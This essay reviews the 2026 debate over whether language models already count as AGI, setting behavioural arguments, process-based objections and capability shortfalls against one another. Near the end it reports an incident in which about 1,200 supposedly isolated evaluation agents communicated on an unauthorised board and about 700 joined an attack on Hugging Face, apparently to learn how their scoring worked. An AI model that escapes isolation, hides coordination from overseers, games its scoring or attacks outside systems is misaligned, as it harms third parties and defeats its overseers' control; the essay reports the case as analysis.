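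They start from the common informal definition that a system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They take breadth to mean having abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth to mean performing well in those domains. They set no exact threshold. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the essay by the philosophy site Daily Nous, they think any precise line would be arbitrary, but people can still recognise clear cases on either side, such as a human and a pocket calculator.

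According to Erika Johnson's article for the University of California, the essay also argues that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human way of thinking or superhuman ability. Experts make mistakes in their own fields, and nobody can do everything. Requiring an AGI never to state a falsehood or misapply a rule therefore sets a standard that no person meets.

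*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the essay, objects that it slips from talking about general intelligence to using the term AGI.

The difference matters because the essay sets aside properties that some definitions of AGI include. It answers the objection that models need far more data than children do by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took a single year. By Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent. The essay also compares current models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked, and concludes that intelligence does not require autonomy. OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI. A model could therefore pass the essay's test and fail both definitions.

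### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues use three increasingly demanding tiers rather than one decisive test, and claim that the best current models meet two of them.

| Tier | What it demands | Met, according to the essay? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal olympiad results, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
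| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed, and few humans meet it |

The best-known evidence for the Turing-test tier comes from an experiment by Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, described in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a model at the same time, for five minutes in total, then decided which was the person. A judge guessing at random would pick the model half the time. Nearly 500 people took part, and a replication allowed 15 minutes.

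In a Turing test, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. With similar instructions, Llama 3.1 reached 56%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the real people. Without a character to play, the two models fell to 36% and 38%, respectively. Both models are now old, but the result still counts as a pass.

It is less clear what the pass shows about intelligence. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%, slightly above the far more capable GPT-4o at 21%. Ben Bergen said that the successful models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system is. Chen and colleagues do not require a machine to resemble a human, so their argument has to depend mostly on the expert tier.

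### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

Chen and colleagues want to judge machines as we judge people, by inference to the best explanation. After watching a colleague draft contracts and deal with an odd case, we conclude that she understands contract law because understanding explains her performance better than luck would. We don't need to look inside her head. Chen and colleagues argue that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than current models provide.

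The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, objected with an old counterexample. A large enough look-up table could hold a good reply to every possible typed message, but no one would call the table intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 sequences of 100 words, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Maudlin accepts that the table could not be built but says his point is conceptual.

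He is right that intelligence cannot be defined as producing the correct outputs. The outputs can still be good evidence of intelligence, because a machine of realistic size that copes with unfamiliar messages must do something other than look up its replies. Maudlin answers that language models prove an unintelligent system need not be unrealistically large, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

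His argument about background information is harder to answer. An inference to the best explanation should consider everything we know, including how the performance came about. For example, a glance is enough to identify fruit in an ordinary shop, but not in one that may stock convincing imitations. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig defend much the same conclusion as Chen and colleagues, but they similarly concede that a person who passes a law exam usually has many related skills, while a model's training may have prepared it narrowly for that type of question.

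Suppose, to use invented numbers, that candidates with broad legal competence, human or AI, pass 90% of the time. If people without it pass 2% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds of competence by 45. If models without it pass 50% of the time because they have practiced on similar questions, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.8. That difference would justify treating a model's pass as weaker evidence than a person's, without any prejudice against machines. A model's success is much stronger evidence when nobody could have prepared it for the task.

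### Parroting

Critics often call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models recombine patterns from their training text without understanding. As Johnson puts the objection, they must therefore fail on truly new problems.

That prediction now has clear counterexamples. Nautilus (2026) reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, open for 60 years. The model supplied the main logical step, and leading mathematicians verified it. A machine limited to repeating solutions from its training text could not have done this.

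A milder version of the objection is that models only interpolate between examples they have seen. One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* believes this but adds that most human work, including science, is interpolation too. Another doubts that it is useful to distinguish interpolation from extrapolation. On this view, the training data has so many dimensions that almost any new input falls outside the region the examples cover, so nearly everything a model does would count as extrapolation.

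The same contributor points to research on induction heads, network components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If a prompt introduces an invented person, Vorkel Tamsin, and later mentions "Vorkel", an induction head can predict "Tamsin" even though the name appears nowhere in the training text, because the network has learned a procedure that works on new material.

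*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) argues that models extrapolate from their training data in a direction set by the prompt. This looks like parroting when the task closely resembles the training data, and like advanced reasoning when the answer is further from the data but the model can still extrapolate to it.

Chen and colleagues therefore have a good answer to the claim that models cannot handle anything new. But success on new problems does not settle whether models meet the knowledge criterion if it concerns how they reach their answers. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, a published response by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, disputes the use of performance as evidence of general intelligence.

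### World models

Another objection is that language models have no world model, meaning an internal representation of how things are and how they would behave. Chen and colleagues reply that a world model "requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". A model that can work out who would lose a parking permit if the town changed its residence rule has this ability in at least that domain.

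That is a reasonable behavioural test, but it does not address the process reading. The clerk who says "six months" only because those words usually follow the question might reason well about an imaginary twelve-month rule, but the clerk's answer still has no connection to the actual regulation. Ali Hasan, also commenting on Daily Nous, notes that the essay does not address John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but produces sensible answers, without understanding them, by following written instructions for manipulating Chinese characters.

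Experiments on the internal workings of neural networks give mixed evidence. In one experiment discussed in The Gradient, researchers trained a network on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and could then predict the state of the board from the network's internal numbers. The network had evidently built some representation of the game. But Othello moves completely determine the state of the board, and written descriptions may not determine the physical world in the same way.

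Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained another network to predict orbits and tested whether it had learned the underlying laws. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes the result as prediction without explanation. Both experiments used special-purpose networks, so neither settles what a large language model represents internally.

### Hallucination and human error

Chen and colleagues say that hallucination is becoming rarer and would not disqualify a model anyway, because people also have false memories and biases and often assert them confidently. In comparing models with people, they claim that a criterion forbidding false statements is too strict, not that models meet the knowledge criterion.

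Humans have general intelligence even though they state falsehoods, overlook their own mistakes and break rules, so general intelligence cannot require freedom from these faults. But this argument doesn't establish whether models meet a more lenient criterion, because it would hold equally well if a model invented references ten times as often as a careless student. Showing that models reach a human standard requires the same comparison with people that Marcus's definition does.

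The comparison has to cover how predictable errors are as well as how many there are. A commenter on Daily Nous observes that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge is thin. The commenter expects her mistakes to cluster there, but describes a model's mistakes as unpredictable. The commenter gives no measurements, but the distinction matters for the verification criterion.

Suppose two clerks each process 1,000 forms and get 20 wrong. One marks 50 forms as doubtful, including 18 of the 20 with mistakes. A supervisor who reviews those 50 leaves 2 mistakes uncorrected. The other clerk marks nothing, so the supervisor reviews 50 forms at random, finds one mistake on average and leaves 19. Both clerks have an error rate of 2%, but only the first shows much ability to check their own work.

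Someone who makes a mistake in a long multiplication but recognizes it as soon as a friend points it out was probably still following the rule. Human mistakes are a reason to accept a success rate below 100% from a model, but they do not show that the model gets its correct answers by following a rule.

David Duffy, another commenter, compares the memory problems of language models to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that damages memory, and says that such deficits do not mean a person lacks general intelligence. This is a fair reason not to treat any single deficit as decisive, but it leaves open how many deficits a system can have and still count as generally intelligent.

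### Generality alone

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had reached the same conclusion in 2023 by putting more weight on breadth. They argued that the models of the time were general in the topics they covered, the tasks they performed, the kinds of input and output they handled, the languages they used, and their ability to take on new tasks from instructions.

The last of these most clearly distinguishes the models from narrow AI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the example of a prompt that asks for "equiantonyms" and defines them as opposites with the same number of letters, such as "light" and "heavy". A model can attempt this without training on the task, whereas the engineers of a narrow system choose its tasks in advance. They compare the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later computers are far faster and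 more reliable.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also distinguish empirical from prescriptive criticism. An empirical critic doubts that a method will work, and a good enough test result refutes the doubt. A prescriptive critic says that a system must pass the test and also be built in a particular way. They reject prescriptive criticism because they think the test should be sufficient, and that people should amend it if it is not. This argument directly challenges the process readings. It is persuasive where a better test is available, but less so in a case like that of the clerk who relied on library cards.

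In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026) argues that "general" is the key word in "artificial general intelligence". Earlier landmark systems each did one thing, while language models can do a great many. Sloan dates the arrival of AGI to 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 outperformed specialised models on a wide range of language tasks. He concedes that current models still cannot deal with most of the physical world and struggle with some puzzles that people solve in minutes.

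Sloan's reading fits the term's purpose of distinguishing general systems from narrow AI, but it fits less well with Gubrud's original definition, which required machines that could take over people's jobs. If GPT-3 was AGI, the label also implies very little about knowledge, verification or rule-following, because GPT-3 often invented facts and struggled with long arithmetic.

*AGI is Here*, a post from February 2026, sets a somewhat higher bar. It lists what its author would probably have required in 2018: novel reasoning, planning, achieving goals, and enough flexibility to make a meaningful attempt at most human tasks. It concludes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 amount to "minimum viable AGI". One reader objected that the post gave no supporting examples, and another that the models are much less competent outside programming.

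### The charge of moving the goalposts

Supporters of this position often accuse sceptics of naming a harder test once a model passes the agreed one. Sloan imagines taking a laptop connected to the models of 2026 back to the GPT-3 researchers in 2020, and is sure they would call the models AGI. A stronger version of the charge is that people in 2010 would have called them AGI too, and that the definition changed only after the models arrived.

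The older literature gives this case limited support. Goertzel and Pennachin wrote in their 2007 book that general intelligence was not a fully well-defined term, and neither their own loose definition nor Legg and Hutter's formula set a threshold. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, offered one of the clearer standards in 2005, when he wrote that real human-level AI would be able to automate most of the tasks people do for pay. He favoured systems that could learn any of thousands of human jobs, which is much more demanding than competent conversation.

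People can also have good reasons to abandon a test. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe reported that a program of about 960 lines, written as an undergraduate project, scored above the human average on some IQ tests. It recognised a few common question types and could do nothing else. Its scores were evidence against using IQ tests to measure machine intelligence.

Whether the charge is fair therefore depends on what the sceptic used to demand. It applies to someone who treated the Turing test as decisive and dropped it without giving a reason once GPT-4.5 passed, but not to someone who has used Nilsson's standard since 2005.

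## The case that correct output is not knowledge or judgement

Nilsson's standard is demanding, but it measures only what a machine can do, and some critics would not accept any such standard on its own. They hold that a system can give correct answers without knowing or judging anything, depending on how it arrives at them. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that people who believe language models have passed the Turing test still disagree about whether passing shows intelligence. The critics think it does not, and that passing a harder test of the same type would not either.

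### The response to the Nature essay

The best-known statement of this position is the reply to Chen and colleagues by Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome; Valerio Capraro, who studies human behaviour; and Gary Marcus. A short version appeared in *Nature*. They begin the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, with the meaning of AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that people later weakened it by equating it with benchmark scores or economically useful work.

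The history only partly supports this. Legg and Hutter made breadth central, but Gubrud's 1997 definition was already based on whether a machine could replace people in industrial and military jobs, so the economic reading is as old as the phrase. Legg and Hutter's formula also leaves out an agent's internal workings, so it is awkward to cite for an argument about process.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues next argue that benchmark success does not entail generality. A benchmark isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and developers with a financial stake in the score have a reason to train on the test itself or on synthetic data that resembles it. They cite a 2025 study of medical AI by Gu and others, in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable after minor changes to the questions. If a model can answer a question about an X-ray without being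 given the X-ray, a correct answer is poor evidence that it can interpret X-rays.

Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. This forecast depends on assumptions about which tasks AI can do. They also cite a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns, but slow adoption could produce that result even with a very capable system.

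The central step in the argument is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen. Few people would conclude from this that the pigeons had a concept of a person that they could reason with. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that language models are increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations of intelligence, and that mistaking them for actual intelligence will lead institutions to trust them with the wrong jobs.

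The pigeons show that a shallow method can succeed on one task. However, those who deny that pigeons can reason about people rely on what pigeons fail to do on other tasks. The example is therefore a good argument for testing more widely, but a weaker one for judging intelligence by something other than behaviour.

### Seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (December 2025) set out the theory behind the response in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the human route to a judgement into seven stages. A person takes in a situation through the senses and other people, works out what is going on, draws on memory and concepts, cares about some outcomes more than others, reasons, monitors their own confidence, and commits to a judgement that reflects their values. They compare each stage with one in a language model's operation and call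 the difference a fault line.

| Fault line | Human route | Model's route | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Perception and social contact | Text | A model treats "say that again and see what happens" as neutral, where a listener would hear a threat |
| Parsing | Recognising objects, people and intentions | Cutting text into fragments | "Therapist" becomes "the rapist" |
| Experience | Remembered events, early intuitions about objects and minds, learned concepts | Associations between words | A model accepts a physical impossibility because similar scenes occur in text |
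| Motivation | Emotions and goals | Calculation without aims of its own | Models rejected harassing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but accepted torturing one |
| Causality | Causal models and "what if" reasoning | Correlations | Performance drops on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships |
| Metacognition | Noticing doubt, withholding judgement | Always producing an output | A model generates "I'm not sure" with no internal signal of doubt behind it |
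| Value | Commitments with real stakes | Predicting probable words | A bad judgement can cost a person their livelihood, while a model loses nothing by contradicting itself |

Some of these examples show models performing poorly, which later training could fix. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that models have become better at detecting sarcasm from text, though they describe the improvement as fragile and usually still below human level. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, since a person who had only the transcript would lack the tone of voice too. Other examples, especially the one for value, would still apply however well a model performed. A critic who cites the seven fault lines together should say whether the argument depends on poor performance or on a difference that would remain even if performance improved.

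They treat text generation as a random walk on a graph, and use this to argue that better performance would not help. Each word fragment is a point, each link has a probability, and the model draws the next fragment at random according to those probabilities. Nothing in the walk distinguishes true continuations from false ones. On this account, a hallucination comes from the same process as any other output, and occurs when the likely words do not match the facts.

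This describes the output accurately but doesn't explain how the network calculates the probabilities. The openings "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Spain is" end with the same word, yet a useful model must assign different probabilities to what follows. The network recalculates the probabilities from all the preceding text at every step, and any knowledge it has would have to enter through that calculation. A person dictating a letter also produces one word after another, and an observer could assign probabilities to those words without learning whether the speaker knew anything. Researchers need experiments like the one on Othello to find out whether a network represents facts.

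The claim about metacognition has a similar gap. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that people can refrain from judging whereas models "must predict". But a model only has to produce text, and that text can be "I don't know". Researchers can measure whether it gives that answer when it is likely to be wrong.

### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the resulting condition epistemia, in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". A search engine returns documents for the reader to compare, but a language model returns a finished answer, so the reader can feel informed though no one has weighed the evidence. They think search and other tools make a model more convincing without making it know more. That seems too strong for a model that runs a program, gets an error message and has to change the code, because something outside the text has corrected it.

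Quattrociocchi gives a simpler example in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, in which a patient learns that their doctor has never encountered a body and has only read millions of patient reports. The doctor's explanations might sound the same as before, but most patients would trust them less.

It is unclear whether epistemia is a property of users or of models. In the article, Quattrociocchi calls it a flaw in how people interpret the models. The December paper denies that it is a psychological quirk, locates it in the architecture, and says that it persists even when the answers are accurate. If it is a fault in users, it does not bear on whether a model is intelligent. People also overrate confident human witnesses, as a mock-trial study cited in the paper found. The architectural version bears on AGI, but it depends on the claim that no evaluation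 happens inside the model, so the term adds no evidence for that claim.

### The experiment on news sources

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) provides the main experimental evidence, from two studies that compared ratings of news outlets. In one, six models rated 2,286 English-language sites as reliable or unreliable. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. The standard was NewsGuard, a service whose expert raters apply a written procedure and had rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and the other 1,098 unreliable.

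Each model received the contents of a site's homepage. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work with three models, prints the instructions. The model had to judge the site's reliability "solely on the contents of the webpage" and give keywords to justify its rating. The instructions did not define reliability.

The models' ratings matched NewsGuard's on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites. Llama 4 Maverick misclassified 35% of them as unreliable, and GPT-4o mini 32%. All six models misclassified reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues think the training data probably associates some right-leaning vocabulary with misinformation, which leads the models to misclassify legitimate journalism with similar wording. The words the models listed as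 decisive on unreliable sites included "trump", "biden" and "deep state", which fits this explanation.

Loru and colleagues then gave models only each outlet's web address. They scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. Gemini scored 0.78 from the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. GPT-4o mini gained very little from reading the page, which suggests that it relied more on recalling an outlet's reputation than on assessing its content. But a well-informed person could also rate many newspapers by name, and few people would say that this person knows nothing about them.

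The other study compared models with people. Fifty Italian-speaking adults with no training in fact-checking rated six Italian news sites each, in a laboratory. Each participant chose five of six criteria, ranked them, browsed a homepage and up to two articles, scored the site on each chosen criterion from 1 to 5, and answered yes or no on whether it was reliable. The session took 15 to 20 minutes, or about three minutes per site. Several copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps, with one copy scoring each criterion and another combining the scores. Loru and colleagues could compare the two groups on 27 sites.

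The people's verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's. The Gemini agents identified every unreliable site but also rejected many reliable ones, including 77% of the sites that people had called reliable. Both groups usually ranked factual accuracy first. After that they diverged:

| | People | Gemini 2.0 Flash agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership transparency | Rarely chosen, often last | Consistently in the top three |
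| Manipulative language and professional writing | Given more weight | Given less weight |
| Consistency of rankings | Criteria spread fairly evenly over the positions | Much more uniform between runs |

These results show that the two groups favoured different criteria, but not that people judged while the models merely imitated judgement. If anything, the people relied more on surface features such as tone, and the agents' focus on ownership was closer to professional fact-checking, as Loru and colleagues acknowledge. When both groups ranked accuracy first, Loru and colleagues attributed the people's choice to deliberation and the models' choice to word associations learned in training. That distinction needs other evidence, because the ranking was the same. Keywords are only indirect evidence, because a model's stated reasons are also output and may not reflect what produced the rating.

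An agent trial in the earlier version comes closer to observing a process, because it recorded what the agents did rather than what they said about themselves. Loru and colleagues let Gemini and GPT agents choose their own criteria for assessing 71 sites and told them to keep asking whether another page or a web search would improve the assessment. Gemini opened specific articles for 21% of the sites and searched the web for 23%. GPT opened articles for 33% and searched the web for 20%. These rates suggest fairly little active checking, but the trial had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would have looked further.

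Later accounts overstate the experiment's findings. The response to the *Nature* essay cites the experiment as evidence that people often withheld firm judgement in uncertain cases while models answered confidently. But the main text of the published study describes required yes-or-no verdicts and reports no measure of confidence or abstention. The *Scientific American* article also describes 50 people and six models facing the news sources together, although the direct comparison involved only Gemini 2.0 Flash. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and several were small, cheap versions even then, so their error rates don't describe current models.

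### Whether only humans are black boxes

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to any comparison of people and models by their output. Vannacci says that Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Nobody fully understands how the mind produces behaviour, and the concept of intelligence comes from human beings. Engineers designed language models, however, and their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of word prediction, is known. Vannacci thinks this principle already explains the models' behaviour, so there is no need to add understanding or intelligence to the explanation. To establish AGI, someone would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

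Probably no machine could meet this condition, because every working machine behaves as its mechanism makes it behave. The same is presumably true of brains, and if neuroscientists explained every human action in terms of neurons, we would not conclude that people had never been intelligent. A mechanical explanation can coexist with a description of what the mechanism achieves. A calculator's circuits fully explain why it displays 56 after someone enters 7 × 8, but the calculator has still multiplied the two numbers.

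"Word prediction" also explains much less than it seems to. It describes what training rewards, but not the procedure the network learned for earning that reward, which engineers did not write. The writer Robert Wright, interviewed by Mounk in *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, compares training to both evolution and learning. He believes that the core functions of the human mind occur in these machines, even though their builders never worked out how the mind performs them. That claim needs its own evidence, but knowing the training objective does not refute it. Vannacci is right that we should use what we know about a system's origins when we interpret its success. Tim Maudlin made the same point about background information.

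### Feser's objection

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that evidence about performance is irrelevant. He objects to Chen and colleagues' definition, which relies on the phrase "cognitive tasks". He says the definition is circular if "cognitive" means "requiring intelligence". He also thinks it is too broad, because an imitation could satisfy it, just as pyrite satisfies a definition of gold as a yellow metal. His third objection is that it lists consequences of intelligence, such as doing mathematics, instead of stating what intelligence is. Feser defines intelligence as the linked capacities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

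Feser then argues that computers cannot have these capacities, because a program responds to the physical form of symbols (their syntax) and not to what they mean (their semantics). The letters "love" usually go with the concept of love, so a program that handles the letters skilfully can produce text that seems to show an understanding of the concept. He compares this to stage magic. However good the trick, we know the performer has not done real magic, because sleight of hand is not the kind of method that could produce it. Likewise, more training would only make the program's imitation of understanding more convincing.

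The criticism of the definition has some force, since Chen and colleagues use examples to convey what "cognitive" means. The magic analogy assumes more than it proves, because everyone agrees that sleight of hand is not magic, but the two sides dispute whether a process that responds to physical form can amount to grasping a meaning. Neurons also respond to electrical and chemical signals. One reader of Feser's post asks how people acquire meanings, when a child learning to speak has only physical sounds and other people's behaviour to go on. A defence of Feser would need an answer that applies to children but not to machines. Feser refers readers to his book for the fuller argument.

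He also uses evidence one-sidedly. He takes a program's confusion about a word as a sign that it never understood, yet when retraining removes the mistake, he says that the simulation has improved. This is consistent on his view, because he regards the matter as conceptual, but in that case the mistakes were not evidence either.

### Differences that never show

Another of Feser's readers asks whether there is anything a computer will never do because it lacks real intelligence. Suppose there is not, and that no test, however long or strange, would reveal the difference in process.

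A defender of the process reading can reply that some words describe how a thing came about. A perfect copy of a painting, for example, is still a copy. "Judgement" may be such a word. If a judge decided every case by tossing a coin and happened to reach the right verdict every time, the losing parties could still fairly complain that nobody had judged their cases. "Knowledge" may be another such word, although philosophers disagree about what it requires.

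That reply works well for those two words, but less well for "general intelligence", by which AGI researchers meant broad competence. Feser's reader points out that a machine that could do any human job and make discoveries unaided would have the same effects on the world whether or not it truly judged anything. A definition with an undetectable requirement would also be impossible to apply to machines or people.

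Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces Chen and colleagues' claim to functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, not the material it is made of. But a functionalist need not favour the behavioural reading. They can care about the roles of internal states, and can deny that a giant look-up table thinks, on the grounds that it has no states that play the roles of beliefs or inferences. This gives the process side a position that does not depend on Feser's claim that computers are the wrong kind of thing. Its requirements would be met if researchers found the right organisation inside a network.

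### Differences that do show

Most of the differences that Quattrociocchi and his co-authors describe should show in behaviour, and their December paper proposes behavioural tests for them. The tests would check whether a system asks for missing information, whether its conclusions change when the causes change and not merely when the wording does, whether it copes when a familiar correlation no longer holds, and whether it declines to answer when nobody could answer responsibly. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI does not reason as people do and also looks for better ways to measure machine cognition.

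A supporter of the behavioural reading can therefore treat the fault lines as a list of places to test, and say that a system which passes everywhere has met the standard. The process side can reply, as in the library card case, that nobody can test everything. Suppose a system handles 300 randomly chosen cases without an error. If its true failure rate were above 1%, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so 1% is a reasonable upper limit. But that limit holds only for the types of case tested. If one in ten cases at work is of a type the test left out, and the system fails all of those, its overall failure rate could be nearly 11%.

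Knowing how a model reaches its answers helps testers find the missing type of case. For example, someone who suspects that a model rates newspapers by vocabulary will test it on a careful newspaper that writes about "the deep state". The process is evidence about behaviour nobody has yet observed, which is a strong reason to study it and to distrust a high score from a system whose method is unknown. This doesn't make the process a separate ingredient of general intelligence, though.

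Reaching answers differently from humans does not by itself count against a system. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, an unfamiliar pattern of ability they call "strange intelligence". A critic who wants to exclude such a system has to explain why intelligence requires a particular part of the human process, such as emotion or bodily perception, and not only show that humans have it.

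### Claims that later systems have weakened

In their response of early 2026, Quattrociocchi and colleagues also wrote that models at the time lacked persistent goals, struggled with long tasks, generalised poorly to new situations, and depended heavily on people to set tasks and correct the results.

The claim that models are generally unable to handle new situations has weakened most. It is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's score on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, even with the neutral harness. The model scored much higher with the harness adapted to OpenAI's models, which suggests that the software people build around a model still matters a lot, so the point about human support partly holds.

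They also played down early AI solutions to Erdős problems as rapid searches through existing techniques, and noted that some of these problems had stayed open because they were obscure. ChatGPT's later contribution to Problem #1196 makes that dismissal less convincing, although one proof cannot establish how general a method is.

Breakouts by OpenAI's agents, one of which Mounk discusses with Wright, are relevant to the claim that people have to set AI's tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a July 2026 case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). During a security evaluation, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the evaluation's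 scoring worked. Nobody had given them that task, but they were still pursuing a score that people had set up, so the episode does not show that they had lasting goals of their own.

These three results do less to weaken the complaint that models are brittle and that their answers change with the wording of a question. None of the results measured consistency, and a system can solve a hard problem once and still answer easy ones inconsistently.

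## The case that current models still fall short of human performance

Some people who deny that AGI exists would accept as AGI any system that could do what people can do, however it worked inside, but they say that current models can't. Benjamin Todd argues this in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) by going through four definitions, in reply to people who had called GPT-5.3 and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, AGI.

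Three of his definitions are DeepMind's "Competent AGI", the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues (on which GPT-5 scored 57%) and OpenAI's charter. The fourth comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who requires AI to be at least as good as people at nearly everything cognitive. Todd thought that models failed all four. They were superhuman at reading and recalling text, he wrote, and expert at programming tasks of several hours, but they were worse than almost all humans at the following:

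- managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom
- finding their way around visually, whether on a simple website or in piloting a drone
- dealing with people who are trying to cheat them, for example when a model runs a vending machine and a customer attempts a scam
- learning from experience that exceeds about a week of context, and knowing how confident to be

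He wrote when GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were current, so parts of the list are out of date. The AGI Society cites a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of using ordinary computer programs. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Anthropic's claim that its newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, beat most purpose-built systems at controlling a simulated two-armed robot. Both results weaken the item about visual skills, but neither measures lasting learning.

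People often reply to Todd that current models already have the raw intelligence and lack only the right software around them. He answers that some of their shortcomings look like a lack of skill, and that software nobody has built yet cannot make a system AGI today.

Ajeya Cotra had made a similar case in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. The policy writer Dean Ball had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra objected that it could not do some useful things that people do, such as managing a profitable vending machine. OpenAI's charter requires only "most" economically valuable work, so a single failure of this kind does not show that a model falls short of the definition. Cotra thinks such failures occur because models are worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, which hurts them on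 long, open-ended projects even though they beat experts at one-off tasks. If she is right, the weakness should appear in any job that takes months to learn, which includes a large share of skilled work.

Cotra would rather forecast a "completely self-sufficient AI population" than argue over the term AGI. She means AI systems that, with their chips, power stations and robots, could go on making copies of themselves if every human died. They would have to mine quartz, make chips from it, repair the power grid and eventually invent replacements for whatever ran out. She thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She guesses that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd, which suggests that the two sides disagree about the future as well as the definition.

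### Which humans to compare with

Todd's verdict depends partly on whom he compares the models with. Here is an imaginary model on three tasks, with invented figures.

| Task | Share of all adults it beats | Share of practitioners it beats | Beats the best practitioner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | 99% | 90% of mathematicians | No |
| Reviewing a contract | 98% | 40% of lawyers | No |
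| Overseeing a six-week renovation | 5% | 1% of builders | No |

Whether the model is at human level depends on which people it is compared with. It will probably outperform a randomly chosen adult on two of the three tasks. It outperforms the median professional on one task and the best expert in each field on none.

Todd defends comparing models with professionals by arguing that employers do not hire people at random. They hire a lawyer for the contract and a builder for the renovation, and a model that will replace either has to compete with that person. François Chollet has instead proposed a test based on ordinary people, which Marcus quoted with approval in 2025. Under this test, AGI arrives when it is no longer easy to find problems that regular people can solve without training but AI cannot. Shane Legg replied that he had used the same test, restricted to cognitive problems, inside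 DeepMind for at least ten years. A model needs less skill to pass Chollet's test than Todd's, but it can have almost no gaps, so the imaginary model fails because of the renovation.

An obvious objection to the best-expert standard is that no human meets it, since nobody is the world's best mathematician, lawyer and builder at once. The objection also applies to "Competent AGI", though its supporters usually don't take it that far. No individual is even a median mathematician, lawyer and builder at once, so this level already requires more range than any person has. It describes what a workforce can do, which is sensible to measure if the concern is jobs or economic growth, but a model could fall short of it and still be more broadly able than anyone alive.

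That reply doesn't defend the model's performance on the renovation, where it does worse than nearly everyone. Todd's list consists of tasks like this, so his case that current models aren't AGI doesn't depend on comparing them with specialists. It does depend on requiring competence at nearly all tasks, rather than just most.

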